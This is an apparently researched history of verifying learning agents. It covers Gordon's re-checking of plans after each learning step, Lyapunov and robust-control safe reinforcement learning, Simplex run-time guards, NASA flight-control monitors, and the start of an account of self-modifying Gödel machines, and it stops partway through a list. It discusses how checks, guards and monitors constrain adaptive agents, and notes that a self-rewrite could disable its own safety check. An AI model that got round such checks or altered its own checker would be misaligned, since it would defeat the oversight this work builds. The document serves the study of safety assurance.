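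This change is an instance of both "stay" and delete+generalise, because the lander deleted its transition to RECEIVING and widened an existing loop. A small variation is an instance of specialise+generalise. Suppose the lander stays in TRANSMITTING only when the far rover is delivering at the same time, and otherwise goes to RECEIVING as before. The old transition remains with a narrower condition, but the joint action that causes the violation has moved to the loop, so the same violation occurs.

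Deletion and specialisation have no such problem. The joint plan permits a sequence only if every agent's own plan permits that agent's part in it. If the lander's plan permits fewer sequences than before, the joint plan may permit fewer too, but it cannot gain any. One agent's deletion can become a specialisation in the joint plan, or the reverse, and both are safe. Several agents can even learn this way without telling each other, and nobody needs to build or check the joint plan.

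A team that shares one plan can use the three two-step operators without re-checking its invariance properties, but one machine must do the learning and send the new plan to all the others before they act on it. Agents with separate plans are more independent, but the only learning steps they can take without a check are those that remove options.

### What removing options can cost

Gordon checks whether a plan is useless by testing whether its language is empty. In 2000, she was still developing efficient ways to do this. The rover example shows how easily a useless plan can arise.

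If the lander deletes its transition from RECEIVING to TRANSMITTING, it has no next state when the middle rover receives while the lander is in RECEIVING. Every possible run from (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING) reaches such a position within two steps, and the machines get stuck there. The joint plan therefore permits no infinite sequence, so P1 and P2 both hold in the formal sense that no sequence violates them, although the far rover may have delivered something that the lander will never receive. A test for an empty language would detect this problem, and Gordon's assumption that the learner keeps every plan complete would rule it out.

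Neither safeguard helps in a case that Gordon herself uses to illustrate safe learning. When the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes the action "transmit", it still has a next state for everything the other machines might do. The deletion preserves P1 and P2, as the theorem guarantees. But the middle rover goes from RECEIVING to DELIVERING only when the far rover delivers while the lander transmits. If the lander never transmits, the middle rover never delivers. Following the plans through, the three machines settle into a cycle:

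(DELIVERING, RECEIVING, PAUSING) → (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING) → (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING) → (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, PAUSING).

The far rover delivers at every step and the middle rover keeps receiving. Once in each cycle the lander performs the action "receive", though nobody is delivering to it. This satisfies P2, which mentions only that action. P1 holds because the middle rover never delivers. The language is not empty, but no sample will ever reach the lander again.

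Gordon does not mention this consequence, and her plans were only simplified illustrations. A better P2 would have required the middle rover to deliver as well, but the original plans would have failed it. They allow the lander to pause every time it could transmit, and then the middle rover never delivers either. With the transmitter working, the plans guarantee only that the middle rover can still go on to deliver from every joint state the machines can reach, and after the deletion it can never deliver.

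Deletion can therefore break a requirement that some outcome remain possible. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a requirement is not about each sequence taken by itself. It holds only if certain sequences exist, so deleting sequences can make it false. Gordon's linear temporal logic cannot express it, because she chose not to consider alternative futures branching from the same point. The requirement that controllers can always recall a rover has the same form.

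The modal mu-calculus can express requirements of this kind, and Sokolsky and Smolka's incremental algorithm of 1994 can re-check them after an edit. Deletions can break such a requirement, so an agent that has to preserve it must check them like any other learning step. Adding transitions is safer. In a single or shared plan, it cannot make an outcome unreachable from a state where it was reachable before. But the agent may now enter new states from which it cannot reach the outcome, so additions also need a check if the outcome must remain possible everywhere.

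## 2000: faster re-checking for the learning steps that can

Removing options is the only kind of learning step that is safe in every arrangement of agents, so an agent that learns in other ways will often have to check its plan again. "Asimovian Adaptive Agents" (2000) describes several faster checks. The quickest take a few microseconds, but they work for only one kind of learning step, and one of them rejects many harmless steps. All the faster checks assume that the plan satisfied the property before the agent learned, and that the learning step changed the next state for one joint action in one state.

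### Checking from scratch

Gordon's programs store each plan as a table with a row for every state and a column for every joint action. Each entry gives the next state, or zero if the plan does not allow that action there. Replacing a zero with a state that already appears in the row generalises an existing transition, and replacing it with a state that does not appear in the row adds a new transition.

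To build the joint table, the program looks up where each agent would go from every combination of individual states under every joint action. If any agent's entry is zero, the joint entry is zero. For three agents with 45 states each, the table has 1,093,500 entries, and building it takes up to about 3.3 million look-ups.

For an invariance property, the full check is a depth-first search. The program follows transitions from an initial state as far as it can before turning back, and marks each state it visits so that it doesn't explore it again. In each state, it looks for a non-zero entry under a forbidden action. In the worst case, it reads the whole table once.

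For a response property, the program adds a small automaton for the property's negation to the joint plan as another "agent". The automaton uses the joint actions to track whether a trigger has occurred and whether a response has followed. It is in a "bad" state while a response is outstanding. If the agents can reach a bad state and return to it, they can repeat that cycle forever without responding, which violates the property. Automata that accept a sequence when it visits certain states infinitely often are called Büchi automata.

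The search for these cycles is nested. An outer search visits the reachable states, and whenever it finds a bad one, an inner search looks for a route back to it. The method was already well known. The model checker Spin used it, and *On nested depth first search* (1996) had revised it to work with a technique for reducing the number of states.

Gordon's table format only allows deterministic automata, and no deterministic Büchi automaton with finitely many states can express the negation of a response property, because its next state after a trigger would have to depend on whether a response ever comes. Gordon therefore checked a weaker "First-Response" property, which requires a response only to the first trigger in each sequence. A plan passes even if the lander responds only to the far rover's first delivery. She argued that this made no difference in her experiments, because the plans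 had no triggers before learning and the program checked them after every step.

Both full checks are sound and complete for the properties they test. They also list every violation they find, which helps if the agent repairs the plan instead of undoing what it learned.

### Updating the joint table

When one agent in a team changes its own plan, rebuilding the joint table repeats a lot of work. Suppose the lander changes its next state for a joint action a in its state v. This can affect a joint entry only if the entry is in the column for a and the lander is in v. Because the other two agents have 45 states each, the program updates at most 2,025 of the 1,093,500 entries, or fewer than one in 500. It can skip the rest because they depend on individual entries that have not changed. The updated table is identical to a rebuilt one, so a full search of it is still sound and complete. The agent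 only has to keep the old table in memory.

In Gordon's experiments, this update took about 0.0005 seconds, compared with 0.19 seconds for a rebuild. But the full invariance search that followed still took about 0.21 seconds, so the update alone only halved the total time.

### Restarting the search at the change

The program can also shorten the search by starting where the plan changed. It starts from the joint states that contain the changed state v and that the previous search visited. From each of these, it follows only the changed action a, then searches normally.

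For an invariance property, the program also keeps the marks from the previous search and stops at any state already marked. This is sound because an action can become newly reachable only at the changed entry or after it. If the changed action leads to a marked state, the program has already checked everything the agents can do from there.

Response properties need more work because the order of actions matters. A new transition between two states that the program has already visited can create a cycle, so the program clears all the marks and searches everything that can follow the changed action. Gordon claims soundness for properties that look forward in time, such as response properties, and for those without a direction, such as invariance properties, but not for those that look backward, such as "every delivery is preceded by a collection".

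The restarted check is not complete for First-Response properties, because it may report a later trigger that got no response even when the first trigger got one. Gordon considered this useful because such a report identifies a real violation of the full response property, which the designer originally wanted.

For invariance properties, she says that the restarted check is complete. This is true of a single or shared plan. Any route to the changed state must reach it for the first time without using the changed transition, so the state is still reachable after the agent learns. With separate plans in a team, however, the check can raise a false alarm. Take two agents:

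- Agent 1 starts in state A, where it always does "go" and stays in A. It also has a state B, which it never reaches, where it always does "rest" and stays in B.
- Agent 2 starts in state 1. Each "go" by agent 1 moves it on, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, where it remains. It does not move while agent 1 rests. It waits in states 1 and 2, and may wait or fire in state 3.

The property is that agent 2 never fires while agent 1 rests. It holds at first because agent 1 never rests. Agent 1 then learns to move to B after it goes while agent 2 waits. The two agents now pass from (A, 1) to (B, 2) and stay there, so agent 2 never fires and the property still holds. However, the restarted search also begins from (A, 2) because the earlier search had visited it, even though the agents can no longer reach it after the learning step. From there, the search follows "go" to (B, 3), finds that agent 2 can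 fire while agent 1 rests, and wrongly reports a violation.

Deleting a transition requires no check, so the marks may still include states that the agent can no longer reach, and these too can cause false alarms. If a check fails and the agent returns to its old plan, it must also restore its old marks. Otherwise, the state where the violation occurred will stay marked and later searches will skip it, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

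In the worst case, restarting saves nothing, because the changed action may lead to a large part of the plan that the agents could not reach before. Gordon's worst-case bounds for the restarted searches are therefore the same as for the full ones. Updating the table does have a better bound, which no longer includes the number of states of the agent that learned or the number of joint actions.

### Two tests without a search

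Generalising a transition in a single or shared plan changes so little that the agent doesn't need to search at all. Suppose the transition from v₁ to v₃ has the condition y, which is a set of actions, and the agent widens it to "y or z". No new state becomes reachable, and only the actions in z can introduce a violation.

Gordon's test for invariance properties is called Inc_gen-I. The agent accepts the change if the previous search never visited v₁ or if z contains no forbidden action. For example, if the property is "never e" and the agent widens a condition from a to "a or c", it only has to compare c with e. The test is sound. It is also complete as long as the marks are up to date, because if the agent can reach v₁ and z contains a forbidden action, the agent can now perform that action.

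For response properties, the test is Inc_gen-R. Let p be the trigger and q the response. The rules are:

- If z contains a trigger, reject the change.
- If every action in y is a response, accept the change only if every action in z is a response too.
- In all other cases, accept it.

Gordon justifies these rules by asking whether the agent might have relied on this transition for its response. If y contains any action that is not a response, the agent cannot have relied on the transition, because it could already have taken it without responding.

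A substitution argument proves more exactly that the test is sound. In any action sequence that the generalised plan permits, each action from z on this transition can be replaced with one from y. The replacement should be an action that is not a response, if y contains one. This gives a second sequence that follows the same path through the old plan, so the old plan permitted it, and every trigger in it has a response. Those responses are also in the first sequence, at the same positions. If the replacements are not responses, all the responses are at positions that did not change. If every action in y is a response, the second rule ensures that the actions from z are too. Since z contains no triggers, the first sequence has no trigger that the second lacks, so it also satisfies the property.

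Like deletion, Inc_gen-R preserves deadlines counted in steps, because the substitution leaves every response at the same position in the sequence. It does not preserve deadlines in clock time if the new actions take longer.

The test also works for delete+generalise and specialise+generalise in a single or shared plan, because the first step of each only removes options. The learning step that broke □(a → ◇d) did so by letting an agent repeat a forever. The test correctly rejects that step because it adds the trigger a to a loop.

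Inc_gen-R is not complete. Suppose that every a must lead to a d, that the plan permits the sequence (a, b, b, d, ...), and that d is the only action on the fourth transition. The agent widens this transition to "d or c". The test rejects the change because c is not a response and (a, b, b, c, ...) may never reach a d. But the plan may well guarantee another d later, or the agent may never do a before it reaches this transition. The test cannot account for either possibility because it examines only a single transition and does not check whether the agent can reach it.

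Rejecting every new trigger is a more serious restriction. In the rover example, every delivery by the far rover is a trigger, so with this test alone the machines could never learn to allow a delivery in a new situation, even if the lander always received something soon afterwards. Gordon suggests running an automaton-based check whenever Inc_gen-R rejects a change. This removes the false alarms and allows new triggers, but the agent saves time only when the quick test accepts the change.

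The time both tests take depends on the number of actions in y, z, p and q, not on the number of states. With 12 joint actions, each test needs at most a few hundred comparisons, however large the plan is. But neither test is sound when an agent in a team changes its own separate plan, because generalising that plan can add transitions to the joint plan.

### The timing experiments

Gordon wrote the algorithms in C and ran them on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. Each test involved three agents with 12 joint actions, and each agent had either 25 or 45 states. At each size, she did six runs with each of five invariance and five response properties, for 30 runs per property type. The plans were random, except that she set some entries to zero so that the plans satisfied the property before learning. These were the entries for forbidden actions when testing invariance properties and for triggers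 when testing response properties.

One set of runs changed a random entry in one agent's separate plan. The other generalised a random transition in a shared plan. These are the average times in seconds for agents with 45 states:

| Learning step | Property | Method | Preparing the joint table | Search or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, separate plans | Invariance | From scratch | 0.192774 | 0.211851 |
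| | | Update, then full search | 0.000492 | 0.206406 |
| | | Update, then restarted search | 0.000617 | 0.000528 |
| Any change, separate plans | Response | From scratch | 0.587496 | 0.183409 |
| | | Update, then full search | 0.001521 | 0.177665 |
| | | Update, then restarted search | 0.001786 | 0.090824 |
| Generalise, shared plan | Invariance | From scratch | not needed | 0.205082 |
| | | Restarted search | not needed | 0.000003 |
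| | | Inc_gen-I | not needed | 0.000002 |
| Generalise, shared plan | Response | From scratch | 0.704934 | 2,870.08 |
| | | Update, then restarted search | 0.000006 | 2,423.55 |
| | | Inc_gen-R | not needed | 0.000006 |

Gordon also prints combined times for the separate plans, but several do not equal the sum of their parts. Adding the parts gives 0.405 seconds for an invariance check from scratch and 0.0011 seconds for the fastest alternative, about 350 times faster. For response properties, the time falls from 0.77 to 0.093 seconds, only about eight times faster, and most of the speedup comes from updating the table. The restarted search for cycles still takes half as long as a full one.

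The large saving for invariance properties is probably due partly to the type of plan. In a random plan with many transitions, the first search reaches most of the joint states, so a restarted search will usually reach a marked state after one step and stop. Plans with fewer transitions might save less. Gordon also tested such plans but published those results in a separate technical report.

The runs with separate plans also contained no violations. Gordon attributes this to the particular random plans she generated, but the experiment's design seems to be the reason. A joint action is possible only if all three agents allow it. If she set the entries for forbidden actions and triggers to zero in all three plans, as her description suggests, then no change to one plan could make such an action possible. These runs therefore show how fast the checks confirm that a safe plan is safe, but not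 how the checks perform when a team member learns something dangerous.

Gordon expected the methods designed for invariance properties to be faster than the general automata-based method, and they usually were. One exception was the general search without violations, which took 0.18 seconds, slightly less than the specialised one. The faster re-checking methods took less time than checking from scratch in every comparison, though the difference between 2,424 and 2,870 seconds for the restarted search after generalisation was not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

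### The "½-billion-fold" speedup

The paper's most striking speedup is for response properties in the shared plan. Checking from scratch took about 2,871 seconds, including the time to build the table, while Inc_gen-R took 0.000006 seconds. Inc_gen-R was therefore about 480 million times faster, which Gordon rounds to half a billion.

The check from scratch was unusually slow in these runs. The same search took 0.18 seconds with separate plans of the same size, where it met no triggers. After generalisation, it found an average of 12,553 violations per run and carried out an inner search for each one. Before each inner search, it erased all the marks left by the previous one. In the worst case, it therefore goes through the whole table once for the outer search and once more for every bad state.

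The standard version of nested search avoids this. As Gaiser and Schwoon (2009) explain in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata*, it starts an inner search only when the outer search turns back from a bad state, and it keeps the marks from one inner search to the next. Because of this order, a state already marked by an inner search cannot be part of a bad cycle, so later searches can skip it. Each of the two searches visits each state at most once, and the total time is proportional to the size of the table.

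Gordon explains in a footnote that she moved the inner search to the start for readability, and for efficiency when the program should stop at the first violation. But in her experiments the search continued past the first violation, so they compare a yes-or-no test with a search that lists thousands of violations.

Her figures suggest that a standard search would have taken roughly 1.8 seconds. Building the table for response properties took about three times as long as for invariance properties, so the response table probably had about three times as many states. Two passes through all of them, at 0.18 seconds for each third, would take about 1.1 seconds, and building the table took another 0.7 seconds. Inc_gen-R would still be about 300,000 times faster, and the ratio would keep growing with the number of states. But most of the published speedup comes from comparing Inc_gen-R with a slow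 method. By contrast, the best algorithm that Gaiser and Schwoon tested was only about 33 per cent faster on average than the one in Spin.

### False alarms

Inc_gen-R was wrong in 33 per cent of its predictions for agents with 25 states and 50 per cent for those with 45. All the errors were false alarms, as expected from a sound test. The restarted search produced no false alarms, although it is not complete either.

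Gordon also reports that the test rejected an average of 0.73 changes per run at both sizes, which is 22 out of 30. If the error rates refer to all 30 runs, as the round numbers suggest, the outcomes were as follows:

| | 25 states | 45 states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and accepted | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless but rejected | 10 | 15 |
| Harmful and rejected | 12 | 7 |

At the larger size, the test recognised only about a third of the harmless changes. These numbers also help explain the 48-minute average for checking from scratch. All the violations would have occurred in seven of the 30 runs, about 54,000 in each. Those seven probably took more than three hours each, and most of the others very little time.

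Gordon replies that the test is so fast that false alarms matter much less. An agent can try many learning steps until one passes, and still finish well before it could have checked a single step from scratch. At these rates, it would need about four attempts on average, or some 25 microseconds. This is a good answer if many different changes would help the agent equally, but it is less convincing if the agent needs one particular change, because trying again will not make the test accept it. The test also does not show how to repair the plan when it rejects a change, so the agent cannot keep what it learned and fix the problem elsewhere.

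The error rates may not apply to real plans. Gordon's test plans contained no triggers before learning, so any change that did not add one was harmless. Whenever Inc_gen-R rejected such a change because it offered a way to bypass a response, the alarm was false. In a working plan, where triggers occur and the agent depends on the responses, some of those rejections would be correct. But a working plan may also have several later opportunities to respond, which the test ignores, so other rejections could be false alarms. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

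### Limits

Gordon's checks can show that a learning step is unsafe, and the more thorough ones can list the violations, but they don't produce a corrected plan. She suggested comparing the time needed for a repair with the time needed to try another learning step.

The checks also assume one change at a time. Allowing a new action in a state may require several changes, and Gordon did not know whether it would be faster to check each change separately, check everything from scratch, or design a new algorithm for whole batches. If the agent checks the changes separately, it may reject a harmless batch because an intermediate plan, which it would never use, violates a property that the finished plan satisfies.

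Like the proofs about safe learning steps, the checks do not cover plans that choose actions at random. Gordon had no faster algorithm specifically for adding a transition, so additions need the same restarted search as any other change. Her programs store every joint state explicitly, so they cannot handle the very large systems that some reduction techniques can.

The timing experiments used random automata and random changes, whereas a learning algorithm would keep only those changes that help the agent.

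## 2001 to 2006: learning controllers, flight software and safe learning agents

Gordon's checks require a plan with a finite set of states, but many learning machines don't have one. A neural network that controls a motor or a valve, for example, takes continuously varying measurements as input. It learns through small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and almost every change produces a controller that nobody has examined. Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers faced this version of the problem at about the time Gordon was writing, and they took most of their mathematics from control theory.

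Control engineers cared most about stability. A controller repeatedly measures how far a machine is from where it should be and sends a correction. The loop is stable if its signals stay finite and settle once the target stops moving; otherwise, each correction may overshoot by more than the last until something breaks. Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and reward, and it may try many unstable controllers before finding a good one. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, imagined an agent learning to control a helicopter rotor and thought it might crash tens of thousands of helicopters first.

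### A region of weights proved stable

Kretchmar's dissertation describes at length a method published a year later in the journal article *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (2001), by Kretchmar, Young and colleagues. The method builds on robust control. Engineers never know a machine exactly, so robust control proves stability for every machine that differs from their model by no more than a stated amount. Kretchmar treated the network's future learning as another unknown in the machine.

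The network runs beside an ordinary controller that is already stable, and the two outputs are added together. The proof tools accept linear components that never change, plus some bounded uncertainty. A learning network is neither linear nor unchanging, so the proof replaces both features with ranges:

- Each hidden unit turns its input φ into tanh(φ), an S-shaped curve. The ratio tanh(φ)/φ always lies between 0 and 1. The proof therefore treats the unit as multiplying its input by 0.5 + 0.5δ, where δ can be anything from −1 to 1.
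- Each weight w becomes w(1 + bδ), where b sets how far learning may move it. With w = 3 and b = 0.2, the weight may end up anywhere from 2.4 to 3.6.

If the loop is stable for all values of the δs, it is stable for every network whose weights lie within those ranges. The ranges form a box around the current weights when plotted with one axis per weight.

The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the stability phase, it looks for the largest box that passes the test. It starts with ranges proportional to the weights, doubles or halves them together until it has one box that passes and a larger one that fails, and narrows the gap between them to about 5 per cent. In the learning phase, the network learns by ordinary reinforcement learning until an update would move a weight outside the box. The algorithm discards that update and computes a new box around the current weights.

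This is re-verification, but each check clears a whole region of future changes, whereas each of Gordon's checks clears a single change. In a run that Kretchmar plotted for a very small network, five boxes were enough for all of the training. The shape of the boxes affects only how often the algorithm must stop to compute a new one. Learning can continue past the edge of a box, because the next box may extend well beyond it. It stops permanently only when the weights approach the limit of what the tool can prove stable, where the boxes shrink to nothing.

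In the terms used for Gordon's checks, the test is sound but not complete, because a network outside the box may well be stable. Even its soundness is qualified with µ-analysis, the more widely used of Kretchmar's two tools. The only available version assumed that the unknown quantities stay constant over time, but a learning network's weights change. Kretchmar called his use of it "technically flawed" but a very good approximation. The other tool, based on integral quadratic constraints, allows the weights to change if they do so slowly enough, which in practice limits the learning rate. Both tools led to the same conclusions about stability on his first two tasks.

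Those tasks were simulations in which an object had to follow a target that jumped at random. Over ten simulated seconds, adding the trained network cut the sum of squared errors from 33.20 to 11.73 on a simple positioning task, and from 246.6 to 76.3 on a task with a mass, a spring and friction. These gains are weak evidence of the method's performance, because Kretchmar deliberately chose poor controllers to leave the network something to improve. On the first task, changing one setting of the ordinary controller from 0.1 to 1 would have made it optimal.

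On the second task, Kretchmar trained the network three times, once with each tool and once with no stability check, and ended with similar controllers each time. But partway through the unchecked training, the network drove the system into a large oscillation that did not die out. Both tools rejected the network's weights at that point. Verifying only the finished network would have succeeded, but too late to prevent the oscillation.

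The hardest test with available figures is a simulated distillation column, where the controls interact in complicated ways and the simulated plant differs from the engineer's model. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues report a squared error of 0.646 for the nominal controller, 0.286 for a robust controller and 0.243 for a robust controller with learning. Learning thus reduced the robust controller's error by 15 per cent, although that controller was already designed to cope with the mismatch. Learning without the stability check eventually did as well, but it again passed through unstable periods.

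Stability is also a rather narrow property. It rules out runaway signals, but a stable heating system can still overshoot a temperature limit before it settles.

### Actions that are safe in any order

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided re-verification by designing the agent's actions so that every way of choosing among them meets the requirement. The proof still holds whatever algorithm the learner uses, even if it chooses at random.

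The proof depends on a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that falls as the system runs. For a ball rolling to a halt, the energy of its motion is such a function. Let T be the set of states that the agent should reach, and let V be a function that is positive everywhere outside T. Suppose that from any state outside T, every available action either leads into T or lowers V by at least some fixed amount Δ. Starting from state s, the system must then enter T within

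V(s)/Δ steps, rounded up.

If the system stayed outside T for that long, V would have fallen to zero or below, but V is positive outside T. For example, if V(s) = 10 and Δ = 0.5, the system reaches T within 20 steps. V never rises above its starting value on the way there, so the same argument gives a safety property (the system stays out of any state where V is higher) as well as a liveness property (it reaches T).

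A second theorem covers systems with random disturbances, where no action is certain to lower V. It requires an upper limit U on V and, at every step, a probability of at least r > 0 that V falls by Δ or the system enters T. A run of n = U/Δ successes (rounded up) is certain to reach T, and any block of n steps has a probability of at least rⁿ of producing one. The probability of failing in m blocks in a row is therefore at most (1 − rⁿ)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The agent eventually reaches T with probability 1, but no time limit can be guaranteed.

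The first guarantee follows the same logic as Gordon's theorem about deletion, although Perkins and Barto did not put it this way. The proof covers the plan that permits every listed action in every state, and the agent's learning only selects from what that plan permits.

### What the restriction bought and cost

Perkins and Barto's main illustration was a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent has to swing it back and forth, adding energy with each swing, until it can coast to the top. In their units, the pendulum has an energy of 0 when hanging at rest and 2 when balanced upright, and they took V to be 2 minus the energy. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy, so they designed two control laws that push this way, one with full torque and one with half. Each action applies one of the laws for one second.

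Perkins and Barto compared four agents, each with less built-in knowledge than the one before. The figures below come from tests without random exploration, over 25 independent training runs. They stopped any trial that reached 900 seconds.

| Actions available | First ten tests reaching the top | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-adding laws | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
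| The same two, plus constant push left or right | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant push left or right | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant pushes and a balancing law, with no automatic coasting | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

The restricted agent was by far the best at the start but slightly the worst at the end. It fell behind because the restriction prevented it from braking hard just before each turning point, as a good policy does. A pendulum gains energy slowly while it is hardly moving, so braking before the turn loses a little energy but gets it moving again sooner.

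The second row shows what happens when a designer adds options to a proved set. The agent can still choose any of the safe actions, but it can also choose others, and in some tests it never reached the top. It had a guarantee while it was learning, but lost it when exploration stopped. During learning it took a random action a tenth of the time, so there was always some chance of adding energy, and the second theorem applied.

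Perkins and Barto found the same pattern, with higher stakes, in a simulated arm with three joints. They wrapped each of four control laws in a check that let the law act only while it lowered V fast enough, and otherwise switched to a law known to lower V. Agents with the wrapped laws had a final average cost of 320, compared with 284 for agents with the unwrapped ones. But the highest cost in any single test was 2,412 with the wrapping and 244,510 without it. For many machines, avoiding a failure with a hundred times the cost would justify final performance that is 13 per cent worse.

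The method's main weakness is that someone has to find V, which requires knowing how the system behaves. Perkins and Barto admitted that with such knowledge the agent could learn in simulation, where accidents don't matter. They hoped to extend the method to functions that work for a whole class of systems, so that the agent could learn on the real machine which of them it was controlling. Researchers took up Lyapunov functions for reinforcement learning again in 2017.

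Perkins and Barto's article is also one of the few documented links between this work and Gordon's. They cited her 2000 paper, described it accurately, and grouped her with Kretchmar because both verify while the agent is operating. They noted that model checking works best with finitely many states, and that it remained to be seen whether her approach could be useful for continuous problems like theirs.

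### Guards and monitors

The wrapped control laws are a small version of a run-time guard, which overrides unsafe actions. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois built a general design, Simplex, around such a guard and described it in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A Simplex system has a complex controller, which performs well but may contain errors, and a second controller simple enough to verify. Engineers work out in advance, often with a Lyapunov function, the region of states from which the simple controller can always recover. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the state stays in that region, and the simple one takes over before the state can leave it. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller was based on the control laws of the older 747.

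A learning controller can serve as the complex controller without re-verification, because the proof covers only the simple controller and the switching rule. This also partly answers Gordon's objection to blocking individual actions, since the guard hands over to a controller that can keep the machine running. However, the proof guarantees only that the machine stays recoverable, and the guard will not intervene if the complex controller does its job badly inside the recoverable region.

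In NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project, engineers put neural networks into a modified F-15 so that the controls could adjust during flight to damage or a jammed control surface. Tests before take-off cannot cover the weights that such a network will acquire in the air. Researchers on the project used Lyapunov analysis to study whether the learning would converge, but a proof of convergence depends on conditions that an emergency may violate, so they also added monitors. Johann Schumann and Pramod Gupta of NASA's Ames Research Center developed one that estimates during flight how uncertain the network's output is. A sudden rise in uncertainty is a reason to stop relying on the network, but low uncertainty does not prove that the next adjustment will be safe.

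### Supervising a team of robots

Gordon's own research also moved towards control theory. She and the control engineer Kiriakos Kiriakidis contributed a two-page paper on adaptive supervisory control to a workshop in 2000 and presented a paper on supervising teams of robots at the American Control Conference in 2001.

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set out the theory of supervisory control in the 1980s. It models a system as a finite-state automaton whose transitions are events. A supervisor watches the events and forbids some of them to keep the system within its specification, but it can forbid only controllable events. In the rover example, it could stop the lander from transmitting but not the transmitter from breaking.

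A supervisor can only take options away, so Gordon's theorem about deletion applies to it. But if a robot drops out and the supervisor adapts by allowing something it used to forbid, the old proof no longer covers the team.

The theory also requires that the team can still complete its task, whatever has happened so far. Gordon's temporal logic could not express this condition, which would catch the lander that gives up transmitting.

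### The meetings of 2000 and 2002

The workshop of 2000 was the first on Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems (FAABS), held in Greenbelt, Maryland, the home of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Gordon presented *APT Agents* there and edited the proceedings with James Rash, Christopher Rouff, Walter Truszkowski and Michael Hinchey. Among the other speakers, Charles Pecheur and Reid Simmons connected Livingstone, NASA's diagnosis software for spacecraft, to the model checker SMV. Sam Owre and three colleagues presented work with the verification toolset SAL, and Hong Zhu proposed specifying an agent's behaviour through scenarios in its environment. Judging by their titles, these papers dealt with agents as designed, while Gordon's dealt with agents that change through learning.

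Learning was the whole subject of a symposium in Palo Alto in March 2002, for which Mike Barley and Hans Guesgen had prepared the ground with a technical report from the University of Auckland. The proceedings, AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, contain ten papers, and they disagree about what safe learning is:

- Perkins and Barto presented their Lyapunov method, with the pendulum as the example.
- Another paper argued that reinforcement learning was a poor basis for safe agents because nobody can readily predict or analyse what it produces. Its remedy was to learn by logic, with methods whose results people can read.
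- David Musliner argued that safety depends on time, both in the behaviour an agent learns and in the learning itself, and that most research ignored both. Gordon had made speed central to her work for a similar reason.
- A team working on a driver's assistant for cars took doing nothing as its baseline. An adaptation is safe if it makes the driver no more likely to choose wrongly than if the system were absent.
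- A group developing agents from software diagrams wanted to write whatever an agent had learned back into its diagram, so that developers could see it before the next deployment.

One contribution reported an experiment on the timing of learning. An agent can learn in a "sandbox", separated from its real work, but this doesn't help if it needs the new knowledge almost at once. The experiment used Blackbox, a planning program that learned rules to guide its search. When Blackbox learned incrementally as it worked, it solved far fewer problems. The experiment tested competence rather than whether a property still held, but it shows that an agent can become worse at its job through learning that looks helpful at each step.

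The remaining papers covered how primates learn new behaviour without disrupting what they already do well, how much autonomy to give an agent, and harmful patterns among adaptive agents. They also included "User-Agent Value Alignment", by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter. Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave an invited talk, *Learning Space Exploration Agents* (2002).

### What continued, and under which name

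Gordon-Spears opens *Asimov's Laws* (2003), her paper for the second FAABS workshop, with the distrust that commercial and military decision-makers feel towards fully autonomous agents, and asks what researchers can do about it. Four of the paper's fifteen references come from the Palo Alto symposium, including the papers by Perkins and Barto, by Musliner, and by Shapiro and Shachter. Perkins and Barto had cited her, so researchers in model checking and control theory were briefly citing each other's work. She also cites David Pynadath and Milind Tambe's reply to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, and a 1991 article by Peter Turney on controlling super-intelligent machines.

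Three years later, Spears (2006) published *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* as a chapter in a NASA book series. None of its 36 references is later than 2001. It cites 15 of the 18 works cited in *APT Agents*, but none of the symposium papers. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the chapter mostly presented the research of around 2000 to a new audience rather than reporting new research.

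The Colorado group continued for longer. Young, Anderson and colleagues (2003) patented their alternating procedure in *Control system and technique employing reinforcement learning having stability and learning phases*. Anderson and colleagues were also preparing to apply the method to a real heating and ventilation system, and the group later extended it to recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs.

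Anyone tracing Gordon's influence has to search under three surnames. She signed her papers of 1998 to 2001, which include the theorems and algorithms of 1998 to 2000, as Gordon, and the 2003 paper as Gordon-Spears. The 2006 book lists her as Spears for the chapter and as Gordon-Spears among the editors.

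## 2003 to 2015: proving a self-modification safe before making it

Gordon's agents change a plan first and check it afterwards, and no learning step can alter the checker. From 2003, a few researchers considered programs that could rewrite all of their own code, including the code that decides whether a rewrite is acceptable. A bad rewrite might disable that check or the means of undoing the damage, so the researchers required a proof before a rewrite takes effect.

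Repeated self-modification is another reason to want a proof. If a program rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. To be 95 per cent confident from tests alone that the failure rate is no higher than this, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure.

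### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, worked out such a program on paper. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about its own proofs.

The machine runs two programs side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the outside world. A proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it is better than not switching. The replacement may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

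"Better" refers to a utility function u, usually the total reward the machine can expect from the current step t to the end of its working life T:

u = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T).

To prove anything about this quantity, the searcher needs axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings. They cover:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory from one step to the next
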